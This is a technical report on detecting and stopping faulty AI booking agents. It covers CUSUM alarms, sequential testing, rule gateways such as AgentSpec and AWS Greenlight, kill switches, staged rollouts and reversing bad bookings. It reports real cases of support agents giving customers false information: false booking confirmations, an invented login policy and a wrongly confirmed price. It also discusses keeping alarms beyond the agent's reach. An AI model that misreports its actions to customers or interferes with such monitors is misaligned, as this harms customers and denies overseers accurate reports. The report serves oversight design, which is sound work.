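With so few checks, a threshold of 6 would give only one false alarm in about three years, so the seller can use a lower one. The next table gives the threshold for each type of check that produces a false alarm about every three weeks. The steps also change with the share of interactions that each check flags.

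| Check | Interactions checked a day | Threshold | Detection delay | Faults by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 2,000 | 6.0 | 5.5 hours | 14 |
| Read-back that catches 60% of faults, with no false alarms | 2,000 | 5.5 | 8.4 hours | 21 |
| LLM judge with the rates Dubey measured | 2,000 | 3.7 | 2.1 days | 130 |
| Reviewers who miss nothing | 40 | 2.4 | 4.6 days | 270 |

These figures are approximate and may overstate the delay by up to a third at the lower thresholds. They still show that an imperfect check of every booking can beat a perfect check of a few. The read-back misses 40% of faults, but this adds only three hours to the delay if the new faults are of kinds it can catch.

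The judge's false positives do more harm than the faults it misses. After the bad change, the share of conversations it flags rises by only one percentage point, and an equal rise in the judge's false alarm rate would look the same. The seller should rule out a recent change to the judge before concluding that the agent is at fault.

Late outcomes add to the delay. If a hotel takes two hours to confirm a room, the total cannot include that booking until the hotel confirms it, and the agent makes another five faults in the meantime.

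CUSUM also needs an accurate figure for the normal error rate. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) warn in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* that a wrong value can significantly affect performance. If the invented seller's normal rate is really 1.5%, an alarm built for 1% goes off about every two days even when nothing has changed.

Ross and colleagues propose a method that works without a known error rate. After each new outcome, it divides the data at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether faults are more common after the division than before it. In simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given the error rates before and after the change. The method raises alarms less readily when faults are rare. It was set to raise a false alarm every 500 observations, but at an error rate of 1% it raised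 one about every 1,000. A new seller with no reliable history could start with this method and switch to CUSUM after measuring its normal error rate.

The seller must also choose what size of rise to look for. With steps based on a rise to 3%, the total climbs steadily only if the true rate exceeds 1.8%. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the alarm depends on a chance cluster of faults and takes about two days. One remedy, which Wang and Xie mention, is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each for a different size of change. The seller could run one for a rise to 1.5% and another for a rise to 10%.

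### Testing the same data repeatedly

After releasing a new version, an engineer may compare its faults with the old version's every few minutes, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the engineer runs it once. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 50%. Repeated tests on a growing data set share data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

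Lindon and colleagues measured the effect by simulating two streams of random numbers from the same distribution, so any difference a test reported was a false alarm. They tested the streams after every new pair of numbers, up to 5,000 pairs, and ran the simulation 100 times. Two standard tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney, gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs, while a sequential test gave none.

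A sequential test avoids the problem by allowing in advance for every look at the data. It puts a wider margin of error around each estimate, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%, however often the engineer looks. For 1,000 observations, the paper's formulas give a margin of 4.3 percentage points either way for a single look and 8.7 for continuous monitoring.

Netflix uses this method for canary tests, in which it gives a new version of its software to a small random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the old version. In one canary test, the new version made films start more slowly, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several types of device, and the sequential test detected it after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous approach would have taken 30 minutes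 or longer.

A travel seller should expect slower detection. The invented seller has one interaction every 43 seconds, while Netflix has so many viewers that a bug immediately affects large numbers of them. Netflix's test also checks for any difference across a whole range of values, so it is poorly suited to rare yes-or-no faults. It would need roughly 80,000 conversations with each version of the agent to distinguish a 3% error rate from 1%, according to the paper's formula. A sequential test designed for yes-or-no outcomes would need far fewer.

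The comparison group is still worth copying because it keeps the seller from mistaking a change in its customers for a change in the agent. If a holiday weekend brings more difficult requests, both versions receive them. CUSUM lacks this protection, but it works when every customer already has the new version and no comparison group remains. The seller can also safely update it after every interaction, because its threshold accounts for continuous use.

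### Splitting the count by route, supplier or version

A fault that affects only one supplier can be hard to see in the overall error rate. Suppose one hotel chain accounts for 100 of the invented seller's daily interactions, and a change to the chain's software raises the error rate on those from 1% to 10%. The seller now has 29 faults a day instead of 20, an overall rate of 1.45%. The overall CUSUM takes more than two days to raise an alarm, and staff must then work out which supplier is affected. A separate CUSUM for the chain raises an alarm after about 16 hours and 7 faults, and staff can see which supplier it concerns.

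Running a separate CUSUM for each type of request can be faster still. If the agent gets every half-trip cancellation wrong, the CUSUM for those requests passes the threshold at the sixth one, which takes about seven hours at 20 such requests a day.

The number of false alarms depends on the method. If the seller has 20 suppliers of equal size and tests each one daily at the 5% level, it will have at least one false alarm on 64% of days. With CUSUM, the number of false alarms depends on the number of interactions. Each supplier's total receives a twentieth of the traffic and gives a false alarm about every 430 days, so the 20 together give about one every three weeks, the same as the overall total. If the seller also splits the traffic by route and by agent version, it has four sets of totals and about four false alarms every three weeks. Raising each threshold by ln 4, or 1.39, brings that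 back to about one every three weeks.

The overall CUSUM is still needed alongside the supplier CUSUMs. If the error rate rises to 3% everywhere, each supplier's CUSUM takes about four and a half days to collect 456 interactions, while the overall CUSUM takes 5.5 hours.

Splitting the data very finely leaves too little in each group. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, ran a separate CUSUM for each trader on Bitcoin-OTC, a site where traders rate one another, to find simulated fraudsters. The median trader had only two ratings. Butt calculated that with two ratings per trader, even the best possible detector that looks at each trader alone could reach an F1 score of only 0.451 against strategic fraudsters. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Similarly, a separate CUSUM for a small hotel with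 two bookings a month would take three months to reach the threshold, even if the agent got every booking wrong. The seller should group such hotels by the software that connects them to its system, since hotels using the same software would share many of the same faults.

Groups can also differ in difficulty. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* applies CUSUM to hospitals that vary greatly, and stresses that a fair comparison has to allow for differences in their patients and in how many they treat. A risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each case its own expected risk of a bad outcome, π. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, every case subtracts ln(1 − π + Qπ) from the running score, and a bad outcome also adds ln Q, where Q is the odds ratio the chart should detect.

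Suppose 4% of the invented seller's group bookings normally go wrong, compared with 0.5% of its simple ones, and the seller wants to detect a tripling of the odds. A correct group booking then subtracts 0.077 from the total, and a correct simple booking subtracts only 0.010. A faulty group booking adds about 1.02, and a faulty simple one about 1.09. A weekend with many group bookings therefore brings more faults but also larger subtractions, so it triggers the alarm only if the agent handles those bookings worse than usual.

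### What monitoring products measure

Some software for building agents already includes alarms. Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio's New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch 'Silent Failures'* announces a product, then in closed beta, that tracks the share of agent responses that fail, the average response time, and the share of sessions that the agent hands to a person, all in five-minute intervals. Companies can set a threshold for each measure, receive alerts by email, and filter the figures by channel or agent type. After an alert, staff can open the records of individual sessions to see where they failed.

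Salesforce uses "silent failures" to mean rising errors, delays and handovers that a company learns about only from support tickets or angry emails. A false confirmation like McCarthy's is even harder to notice because no response fails. None of the three measures, as described, would count it, so the seller would have to add the results of its own read-backs.

Five-minute intervals also suit large sellers better than small ones. The invented seller has about seven interactions in each interval, so a single fault raises that interval's error rate to about 14%. With a 10% threshold, the seller would get an alert for nearly every fault, or about 20 on a normal day. A CUSUM run on the same outcomes would trigger an alert only when faults came unusually close together.

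The CNCF account recommends an alert when one session costs several times the agent's recent average, because a sudden rise in cost nearly always means a bug, such as the agent calling the same tool repeatedly. This alert might catch an agent that keeps retrying a payment, but it would not catch one that moves a flight to the wrong day, since the session costs the same as if the day were right.

It also gives a practical limit on splitting. If engineers label measurements with unique values such as session numbers, the number of separate counts can grow until the metrics server crashes. Suppliers, routes and agent versions are usually safe labels, but reservation codes are not.

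### Getting an alarm to a person who acts

Alarms do not shorten the detection lag if staff ignore them, which they may do when most alarms are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Lindon and colleagues warn that false alarms erode trust in a test and send developers looking for defects that do not exist.

Suppose the invented seller has four real rises in its error rate a year. With a false alarm every three weeks, it also gets 17 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in five is real. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7.4 cuts the false alarms to about four a year, so half of all alarms are real. But each real rise then goes unnoticed for another 1.3 hours, during which the agent makes about three more faults. That seems worthwhile if it persuades staff to take every alarm seriously.

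Weak signals, such as the judge's flags, should go into the reviewers' queue without interrupting anyone, since a delay of a few hours there does little harm. An alarm on the overall error rate should trigger a phone call.

Repeated messages about one problem also tire people. To prevent this, Salesforce includes a pause after each alert, 30 minutes by default. The invented seller's agent makes only one or two faults in that time, even after the bad change. But a pause that silences every alarm could hide a second, unrelated problem, so the seller should apply it only to the alarm that went off.

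Each alarm needs a named person who must respond, and a second who takes over if the first does not acknowledge it within, say, 15 minutes. If alarms go to a shared inbox, each employee can assume someone else is dealing with them. If an alarm arrives there at 11 p.m. on Friday and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent makes another 145 faulty bookings, about ten times as many as before the alarm. The person on duty also needs the authority to stop the agent without waiting for a manager.

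The alarm should not depend on the system it monitors. In Wu's 13-hour incident, the software removed every message before it reached the user, and an alarm sent by the same route would have disappeared too. The seller can run the alarm on a separate service with its own login and send alerts by phone call or text message. The agent should not have permission to change the thresholds or mute the alarm.

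If the read-backs stop running, the CUSUM receives no faults and its total never rises, so a broken monitor can look like a healthy agent. The CNCF account advises engineers to let the agent continue when the system that records its actions is unreachable, so that customers do not have to wait. A booking agent set up this way keeps changing reservations while nobody can see the results. The seller therefore needs a separate alarm for missing data.

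Netflix watches for missing events in a similar way. Its application sends a message whenever a film starts, and a drop in these messages reveals playback failures. The invented seller could count completed read-backs, expecting about 21 every 15 minutes and fewer at night. If none arrives in 15 minutes during the day, a separate service should phone the person on duty, who must find out whether the bookings, the checks or both have stopped.

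## Stopping the agent

When the error-rate alarm goes off, the person on duty must decide how much of the agent to stop. Switching it off completely ends the faults but also stops the conversations that would have gone well, which were 97% of the total even after the invented seller's bad software change. A narrower step disturbs fewer customers but stops the faults only if it covers their cause. This table lists the steps from narrowest to widest.

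| Intervention | Trigger | Who may order it | Cost to customers with sound bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to confirm | A change that is hard to undo | The software, under a standing instruction | One more question |
| Block one action by rule | A command that breaks a written rule | The software, under rules a manager has approved | Some correct requests go to staff |
| Hand the conversation to staff | A failed check, low confidence or a customer's request | The software, the agent or the customer | A wait for an employee |
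| Disable one tool or route | Several faults with the same tool, supplier or type of request | The person on duty | A wait for everyone with that type of request |
| Return to the previous version | A rise in faults soon after an update | The person on duty, or the software after an alarm | Little, if the old version still works |
| Switch the agent off | An unknown cause, a spreading fault or a loss of monitoring | The person on duty, or the software at a severe threshold | A wait for everyone |

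Suppose the bad change affects only date changes, of which the invented seller has 300 a day, and engineers need eight hours to fix it. If nobody intervenes, the agent makes 20 faulty bookings in that time. Disabling the date-change tool prevents about 14 of them and sends 100 customers to staff. Switching off the whole agent prevents all 20 but sends 667 customers to staff, so preventing the last six faults makes another 567 people wait. Returning to the previous version prevents 13 and sends nobody to staff, provided the update was the cause.

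### Confirmation and habitual approval

A confirmation step holds a command until the customer agrees to it, but it helps only if the question describes what the command will do. If Delta's assistant had asked Colleen McCarthy whether to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return, she would have said yes and might still have lost both. The software should therefore build the question from the command and the supplier's quote, not from the language model's account of them. For example, the question could read, "This will cancel both flights and refund 32,400 miles. Go ahead?"

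Suppose half of the invented seller's 2,000 daily conversations end in a change to a booking or payment, and 10 of those 1,000 changes contain an error that a well-designed question would show the customer. If customers spot six of the 10, the seller has 14 faults a day instead of 20. The other 990 customers each spend perhaps ten seconds on a question they didn't need.

Customers may not read the question, though. Most have clicked "OK" in many boxes on other websites, and a traveller in a hurry may do the same here. The problem could be worse for an employee who has to approve every change, because 99 out of 100 are correct. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, and the employee also has to watch for something that seldom appears.

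Approving all 1,000 changes at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours a day. In Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026), Julia White, the marketing chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says such reviews take away part of the benefit companies expected from agents. AWS sells an alternative, but the time needed for the reviews supports her claim.

A seller can reduce habitual approval by asking employees to approve fewer changes. If 100 of the 1,000 changes are hard to undo, and they contain five of the 10 errors, an employee who reviews only those sees one error in every 20 requests instead of one in every 100. Reviewing them takes 50 minutes. The other five errors go through without review, so the read-back has to catch them.

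The seller can also ask for an answer that requires reading. A customer who has to pick a flight from a list to cancel it can't do so by reflex, as she could with a "yes" button. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for the few changes that could ruin a trip.

### Rules that block a command

A rule can stop a faulty command without anyone having to notice it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for such rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user usually means their son, but the agent could pick a colleague with the same name. The rule runs before any transfer, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, it makes the agent check with the user.

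Besides asking the user, a rule can make the language model re-examine its plan, run a different action or stop the agent's action. For the invented seller, a rule against losing the second half of a trip might look like this:

```
rule @keep_the_other_flight
trigger CancelWholeBooking
check customer_keeps_a_flight
enforce stop
end
```

The rule runs whenever the agent tries to cancel a whole booking. If the stored request shows that the customer wants to keep one of the flights, the software refuses the command. A rule can also run when the agent is about to finish, so the seller could use one to require a read-back before the customer gets a confirmation.

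In tests, AgentSpec's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions in a set of household robot tasks. The rules also kept self-driving software within the law in every scenario tested. The checks added only milliseconds of delay. None of the three test sets involved bookings, and people wrote the rules for known dangers, so these figures do not show how many unforeseen faults a travel seller's rules would stop.

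Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. In the robot tasks, these rules identified 71% of the hazards, and about 96% of their warnings were correct. A travel seller can expect a lower share of correct warnings, because hazards are probably much rarer among its bookings than in a test built around them. The generated rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios.

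### How AWS Greenlight works

In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that writes, checks and enforces rules for agents. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced it with an example, according to Goldstuck in *AWS re:Invent*. In it, an airline cancels the flight of two parents and two small children, and an agent has to rebook all four on the same new flight. The agent should also carry over their paid bags, seat preferences and frequent flyer status.

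Garman argues for strict rules because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each decision right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. A booking takes far fewer decisions, but ten decisions at that accuracy would still leave about 1% of bookings faulty, which is the invented seller's normal rate.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process, which for a travel seller would go roughly as follows:

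1. Greenlight blocks every tool and network connection, and the seller lists the ones the agent may use.
2. A language model drafts rules from material the seller selects, such as its procedures and the logs of past tool calls.
3. Greenlight looks for rules that conflict, and for ways the agent could reach systems outside its permitted access.
4. Before accepting a change, staff see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked.
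5. The approved rules run outside the agent, which cannot change them. They check every tool call and block the ones that break a rule.
6. Greenlight later proposes changes based on the agent's recent activity, and staff decide whether to approve them.

One place to run the rules is a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS, this gateway blocks everything by default, and each policy permits particular tool calls under stated conditions. The policies are written in Cedar, a language that people can read and software can analyse.

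Greenlight checks the rules through automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. This covers every case in the model at once, while a conventional test tries only the examples someone thought of. Suppose the invented seller has one rule that guarantees a full refund when a hotel cancels, and another that forbids the agent from refunding more than $500. Automated reasoning should find that the two rules conflict for an $800 room, a case a tester might never try.

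The preview in step 4 also helps customers whose bookings are correct. A $500 limit on refunds could stop one faulty refund a day but send 60 correct ones to staff. The seller can discover this by testing the rule on last month's calls, before any customer has to wait.

Delta was a development partner for Greenlight and plans to use it to verify that its agents follow its policies, according to MarketBeat's machine-written news report *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. The service was still in preview in December 2026, so Delta's use of it shows interest but doesn't establish that Greenlight reduces faulty bookings.

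### What a rule can guarantee

AWS's Garman said the mathematics makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Bice, also of AWS, made a narrower claim in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

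The two statements are compatible, but a seller needs Bice's version. For example, a rule might require everyone on a reservation to travel on the same flight. If all commands pass through the gateway and it has access to the full passenger list, the agent cannot split a family on one reservation. But if the parents and children are on separate reservations, the family may still end up on different planes, because each reservation satisfies the rule.

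Like a read-back, a rule can't catch a misread "Tuesday", because either date is valid. A rule also doesn't control what happens after a permitted command leaves the gateway. One possible explanation of McCarthy's case is that Delta's systems turned a request to cancel one of his flights into a cancellation of both. If so, a rule on the agent's command would have let the request through.

The agent's messages to customers need a separate check, because checks on tool calls don't cover them. AWS has another service that uses formal logic to compare a model's answers with a written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the AWS customer defines that policy. AWS's *Prove it part 2* adds that a sound reasoning system may answer "I cannot determine this" instead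 of guessing. A travel seller would have to decide what happens then. For a payment or cancellation, the safest choice is to hold the command and call an employee.

Rules that block commands are better at preventing harm than at producing a good result. Bice gives the example of an airline rule that the agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A gateway can refuse to cancel the old flight until the passenger has a seat on a new one. But if every flight is full, the passenger is stranded anyway, even though the agent has broken no rule.

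A mistaken rule also causes the same fault repeatedly. If the invented seller allows refunds only to the original card, the agent can't refund any customer whose card has expired. This fault is at least easy to notice, because handovers to staff rise as soon as the rule takes effect.

### Handing a conversation to staff

Travel platforms commonly send a case to staff when the system's confidence score for a prediction falls below a set threshold, according to ByteByteGo's *AI Customer Support at Scale*. A higher threshold prevents more errors but gives staff more work. Staff tend to handle disputes, high-value claims and anything involving safety, whatever the score.

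Confidence is a poor guide to silent failures, because an agent can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A failed read-back is a better trigger for handing a conversation to staff. If the invented seller's read-back catches 60% of faults and raises no false alarms, staff receive 12 conversations a day, which take two hours at ten minutes each. The monitor that Huang and colleagues tested would flag nearly all 20 faults, but also about 244 sound conversations. Handling all the flagged conversations would take staff 44 hours a day, and more than nine in ten of those customers would wait unnecessarily.

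ByteByteGo recommends sending the employee a summary of the conversation, the facts gathered, the current state of the reservation and a translation if necessary. Without these, the customer has to explain everything again. If a fault is suspected, the reservation details have to come directly from the supplier's system, because the agent's summary may repeat the false confirmation and an employee who relies on it could reassure the customer a second time. The software should also prevent the agent from changing that reservation until the employee has finished.

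### Rolling back and switching off

If faults rise after an update, the best first response is usually to return to the previous version. This does not fix faults caused by a hotel chain's software, which affect every version of the agent. It also leaves false notes in the agent's memory, so the old version may repeat the new one's errors. If a supplier has changed its system since the update, the old version may send commands that the system no longer accepts.

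If the cause is unclear, the seller can let the agent answer questions but take away every tool that changes a booking or payment. The agent can still wrongly tell a customer that Tuesday is full, but it can no longer cancel her flight.

Switching the agent off completely is hardest for sellers that depend on it most. Handling 2,000 conversations a day at ten minutes each would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A seller that has replaced most of its staff with the agent doesn't have those people. It needs a form where customers can leave requests, and a rule for which customers to call first, such as those who travel within two days.

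Delta has built an automatic kill switch for its AI agents. Delta's chief architect, Brittany Doncaster, described it in December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개*, which summarizes a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. Delta keeps evaluating its agents after launch, including whether their answers are accurate and whether they use the right tools. If an agent's score falls below one threshold, staff get an alert, and if it falls below a lower one, the switch cuts off traffic to that agent within seconds. Delta can also apply the switch to all its agents at once.

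Seconds matter at an airline's scale. Bice gives the example of 100,000 booking changes a day with 1% going wrong, which would strand 1,000 passengers a day, or about 10 every 15 minutes. The invented seller's agent makes fewer than one faulty booking in 15 minutes, even after the bad change, so the person on duty can use that time to check whether an alarm is real before switching off the agent. This check is worth doing if half of the alarms are false.

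Low evaluation scores trigger Delta's switch. If the evaluation counts a false confirmation as a good answer, the score stays high and the traffic continues. It is unclear whether the switch covered Concierge when McCarthy lost her flight.

Stopping the agent suddenly can also cause faults. It might have cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one. If conversations last six minutes, the invented seller has about eight in progress at any moment. The software should complete any half-finished change or send it to an employee. It also has to cancel commands queued for retry and withdraw the agent's access to suppliers' systems. Otherwise bookings may keep changing after the agent has stopped talking to customers.

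### Who has the authority

Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do. But in a 2026 SAP LeanIX survey cited by Expansión, 48% of organisations had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing agents, and only 17% could see how well their agents performed and followed the rules. SAP LeanIX is a software vendor with an interest in the subject, so its survey may overstate the problem.

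Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should require the named manager's approval, an explanation of the fault and a successful repeat of the requests that failed. A mistaken one-hour shutdown at the invented seller sends about 83 customers to staff, while a mistaken restart brings back a fault that may go unnoticed again. Doncaster says that Delta decides how it will stop an agent before it puts the agent to work.

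The seller can also limit in advance how much damage the agent can do. AWS's Garman wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer, according to Observer. If the invented seller's clerks need a supervisor's approval for refunds over $500, its agent should need it too.

### Starting with a small share of customers

In a staged rollout, a new version first serves a few customers and then more, in steps. With fewer customers on the new version, fewer faults occur between the alarm and someone acting on it. The number of faults before the alarm stays the same. After the bad change, a CUSUM with a threshold of 6 still needs about 456 interactions, 14 of them faulty, whether they happen in an afternoon or over a week.

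| Share of traffic | Time until the alarm | Faults by then | Further faults if stopping takes 8 hours | Total faults if the seller relies on complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 days | 14 | 1 | 50 |
| 25% | 22 hours | 14 | 5 | 170 |
| 50% | 11 hours | 14 | 10 | 320 |
| 100% | 5.5 hours | 14 | 20 | 620 |

The last column uses the earlier formula, with 5% of customers reporting a fault and each report taking 10 days. Limiting the new version to a small share of traffic helps far more here, because the time customers take to complain doesn't depend on how many others use it. A seller with weak monitoring therefore gains most from a staged rollout. A small share also helps when an alarm goes off late on Friday and nobody responds until Monday morning. At 5% of traffic, the agent makes 7 more faulty bookings over the weekend instead of 145.

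The seller can also use a more sensitive alarm at first. With only 100 interactions a day, a threshold of 6 gives a false alarm about every 430 days. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 gives one about every three weeks, as at full traffic, and cuts the average detection delay to 2.4 days and 7 faults. A false alarm also causes little disruption at this stage, because the seller can move those 100 daily customers back to the old version.

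Each stage has to last long enough for the alarm to work. A seller that leaves the 5% stage after two days has seen only 200 interactions with the new version, which would include about six faults if the fault rate is 3%. Rare requests need more time. The invented seller gets 20 requests a day to cancel half of a trip, so a 5% group includes about one a day. If the agent gets every one wrong, a separate count for those requests takes six days to raise an alarm, compared with seven hours at full traffic.

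The first group should also be chosen at random. Volunteers may be experienced travellers who check their bookings and avoid complicated requests, so a version that works for them could still fail for people travelling as families or groups.

Delta's rollout of Concierge shows how quickly the share of users with access can grow. *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* (Falconer, 2026) reports that the airline started with a small group and expanded access in phases, from 5% of app users in June to more than half by 10 July and every member of the loyalty programme in August. A month per stage is ample for an error-rate alarm at a large airline, but short for faults that people discover at the airport. Travellers book about half of all flights around a month or more ahead, so many customers with a wrong date would still be waiting to travel when the next stage began.

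When McCarthy complained, most app users already had Concierge. By the time it opened to all members, it had supported thousands of customer interactions, according to Falconer. If there were 5,000 interactions and 1% were requests to cancel half of a trip (both numbers are invented), there would have been 50 such requests. Even if all 50 had gone wrong, a 5% reporting rate would have produced only two or three useful complaints.

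### How quickly two companies reacted

In two public cases, support agents gave customers false information. Both cases suggest how a company finds out about such errors and what it does next, though neither involved travel or a changed booking.

In July 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap took its agent offline. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) credits the news site SmartCompany with first reporting the incident. An email told a customer that the price of a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer questioned the increase, the agent apologised for the "unclear messaging" and confirmed the wrong price.

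A spokesperson said that the company had "immediately shut down" the agent, sent the customer a correction and dealt with the root cause, but did not say how many hours the shutdown took. It is also unknown how long the company took to discover the false answer. The spokesperson was responding to SmartCompany's report, so the company may have learned of the fault from a journalist.

Mitchell mentions only one affected customer, but the company could not know at first whether others had received the same wrong answer, so shutting down the agent may not have been excessive. Returning to an earlier version might not have helped, because the error began in an email. Once the company understood the cause, a narrower step would have been enough, such as a rule that the agent may quote a price only from the current price list.

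In the second case, from April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they switched devices. An AI support agent called "Sam" told them by email that this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that no such policy existed. A user posted about the problem on Hacker News and Reddit, and others cancelled their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then acknowledged the false answer on Reddit and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

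The company responded publicly in less than a week, since the first post and Truell's reply both came in the week before Goldman's article of 19 April. The date of Sam's first false email is not known, and Truell, as Goldman quotes him, does not say that the company switched the agent off.

Many of Cursor's users had the same problem in the same few days, and they could use public forums to compare the answers they got. Most travellers with a wrong date have no easy way to find others with the same problem.

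In both cases, outsiders can't calculate how many faults occurred before detection because the starting time is missing. A seller can avoid this gap by recording, for each incident, when the first faulty interaction took place, when an employee recognised the fault, and when the agent stopped making it. If the agent continues for eight hours after an employee recognises the fault, as in the rollout table, a better alarm won't prevent the 20 faults that the invented seller's agent makes in that time.

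## Finding and reversing the bad bookings

Stopping the agent prevents new faults but doesn't help customers who already have a wrong booking. After a 10-day reporting delay, the invented seller has 220 such customers, and most of them don't know it yet. The seller has to find them, correct their bookings while it still can, and settle who pays.

Engineers use "rollback" to mean both returning an unfinished conversation to an earlier point and reversing a completed booking. Software can restore a conversation exactly, but the airline will still have the booking on record. If an agent returns to a point before it booked a flight and tries again, it may book a second one.

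### Restarting a conversation from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the conversation at a particular step. If a check fails before the agent has sent the booking command, the software can return to the checkpoint and let the agent try again. The customer notices only a short delay.

Dubey tested this on runs that the fixed checks had flagged. The software restored each run to the last step where the agent had gathered information, and the agent continued from there. The table gives results for 55 failed runs, averaged over three repeats.

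| What the software told the agent | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent simply tried again | 16% |
| Which check had failed, without any values | 45% |
| To check its work again | 36% |
| What the check had found, with the values | 36% |
| To use its calculator | 28% |

After a correction for testing several prompts, only the 45% result is clearly better than simply trying again. Agents recovered no more often when the message included the values than when it told them only which check had failed, even though the message with the values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs.

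Across the test's 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It recovered 25 failed runs and spoiled no successful ones, because the checks hadn't flagged any of those. A check that raised false alarms would also restart conversations that were going well, and some of those might then fail.

Restarting doesn't help when the tool itself is broken. In a smaller test with planted faults, restarting fixed four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the runs with other kinds of fault. If a hotel's price tool returns the wrong rate, it will probably return the same rate after a restart.

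*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent finish before intervening. The system diagnoses a failed run, writes guidance for the next attempt and restarts the task, up to three times. It also monitors each new attempt and repeats the guidance if the agent strays from it. With Qwen3.7-max on τ-bench tasks, the system repaired 85 of 123 failed runs (69%), while repeating the task without guidance repaired 43%. In banking, the hardest domain, it repaired 59%, compared with 27% for repetition alone. It repaired 11 of 14 failed airline runs, compared with 8 for repetition alone, but 14 runs are too few to show much.

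These figures don't show that AgentTether works better than Dubey's method, because the two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of failure. Dubey also declines to compare them. The number of attempts matters a good deal too. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 16% chance of recovering at each one would succeed at least once in three attempts 41% of the time, close to the 43% that Zhao and colleagues measured for plain repetition.

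AgentTether would also be harder to use with live customers. It starts only after the benchmark has marked a run as failed, and a seller has no benchmark to check live bookings against. A real customer also probably won't repeat the whole conversation three times, as a simulated one will.

Zhao and colleagues examined 78 banking failures in which the agent took a wrong action or missed a required one. The first such error typically came four required steps before the end, so a checkpoint just before the booking command may be too late. If the agent misread "Tuesday" at the start of the conversation, the text restored from that checkpoint still contains the misreading.

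Nearly all agents followed the guidance immediately after the restart, but half had broken it by the thirteenth tool call. A seller should therefore repeat the same check after a restart and hand the conversation to an employee if the agent fails it a second time. If checks before the booking command caught 10 of the invented seller's 20 daily faults, and 45% of restarts worked, the agent would correct four or five itself and staff would receive the other five or six.

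### Sagas and compensating actions

The usual method for reversing completed steps comes from database research. Long transactions can tie up a database and delay other users' work. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes dividing a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to make up for the part it has completed.

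A trip with a flight, a hotel and a rental car makes a simple saga:

| Step | Compensating action | What the software needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | Cancel the flight and refund the fare | The airline's confirmation reference |
| Book the hotel | Cancel the room | The hotel's booking number and cancellation terms |
| Rent the car | Cancel the rental | The rental company's booking number |

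If the flight and hotel bookings succeed but no car is available, the software cancels the hotel, then the flight. It works in reverse order because a later booking may depend on an earlier one. For example, the hotel may have given a discount to guests with a flight booking, and could raise the room price if the flight were cancelled first.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI agents, which decide their steps as they go, so a developer can't write the recovery code in advance. RAC records every tool call in a log, with its inputs and result. When a call fails, RAC tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards and runs the compensating action for each completed call.

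To reverse a flight booking, RAC needs the information that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight" and that the cancellation requires the confirmation reference from the original booking. Tool builders can supply this information in the tools' descriptions, or the agent's developers can define it. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer it, which adds another possible source of error.

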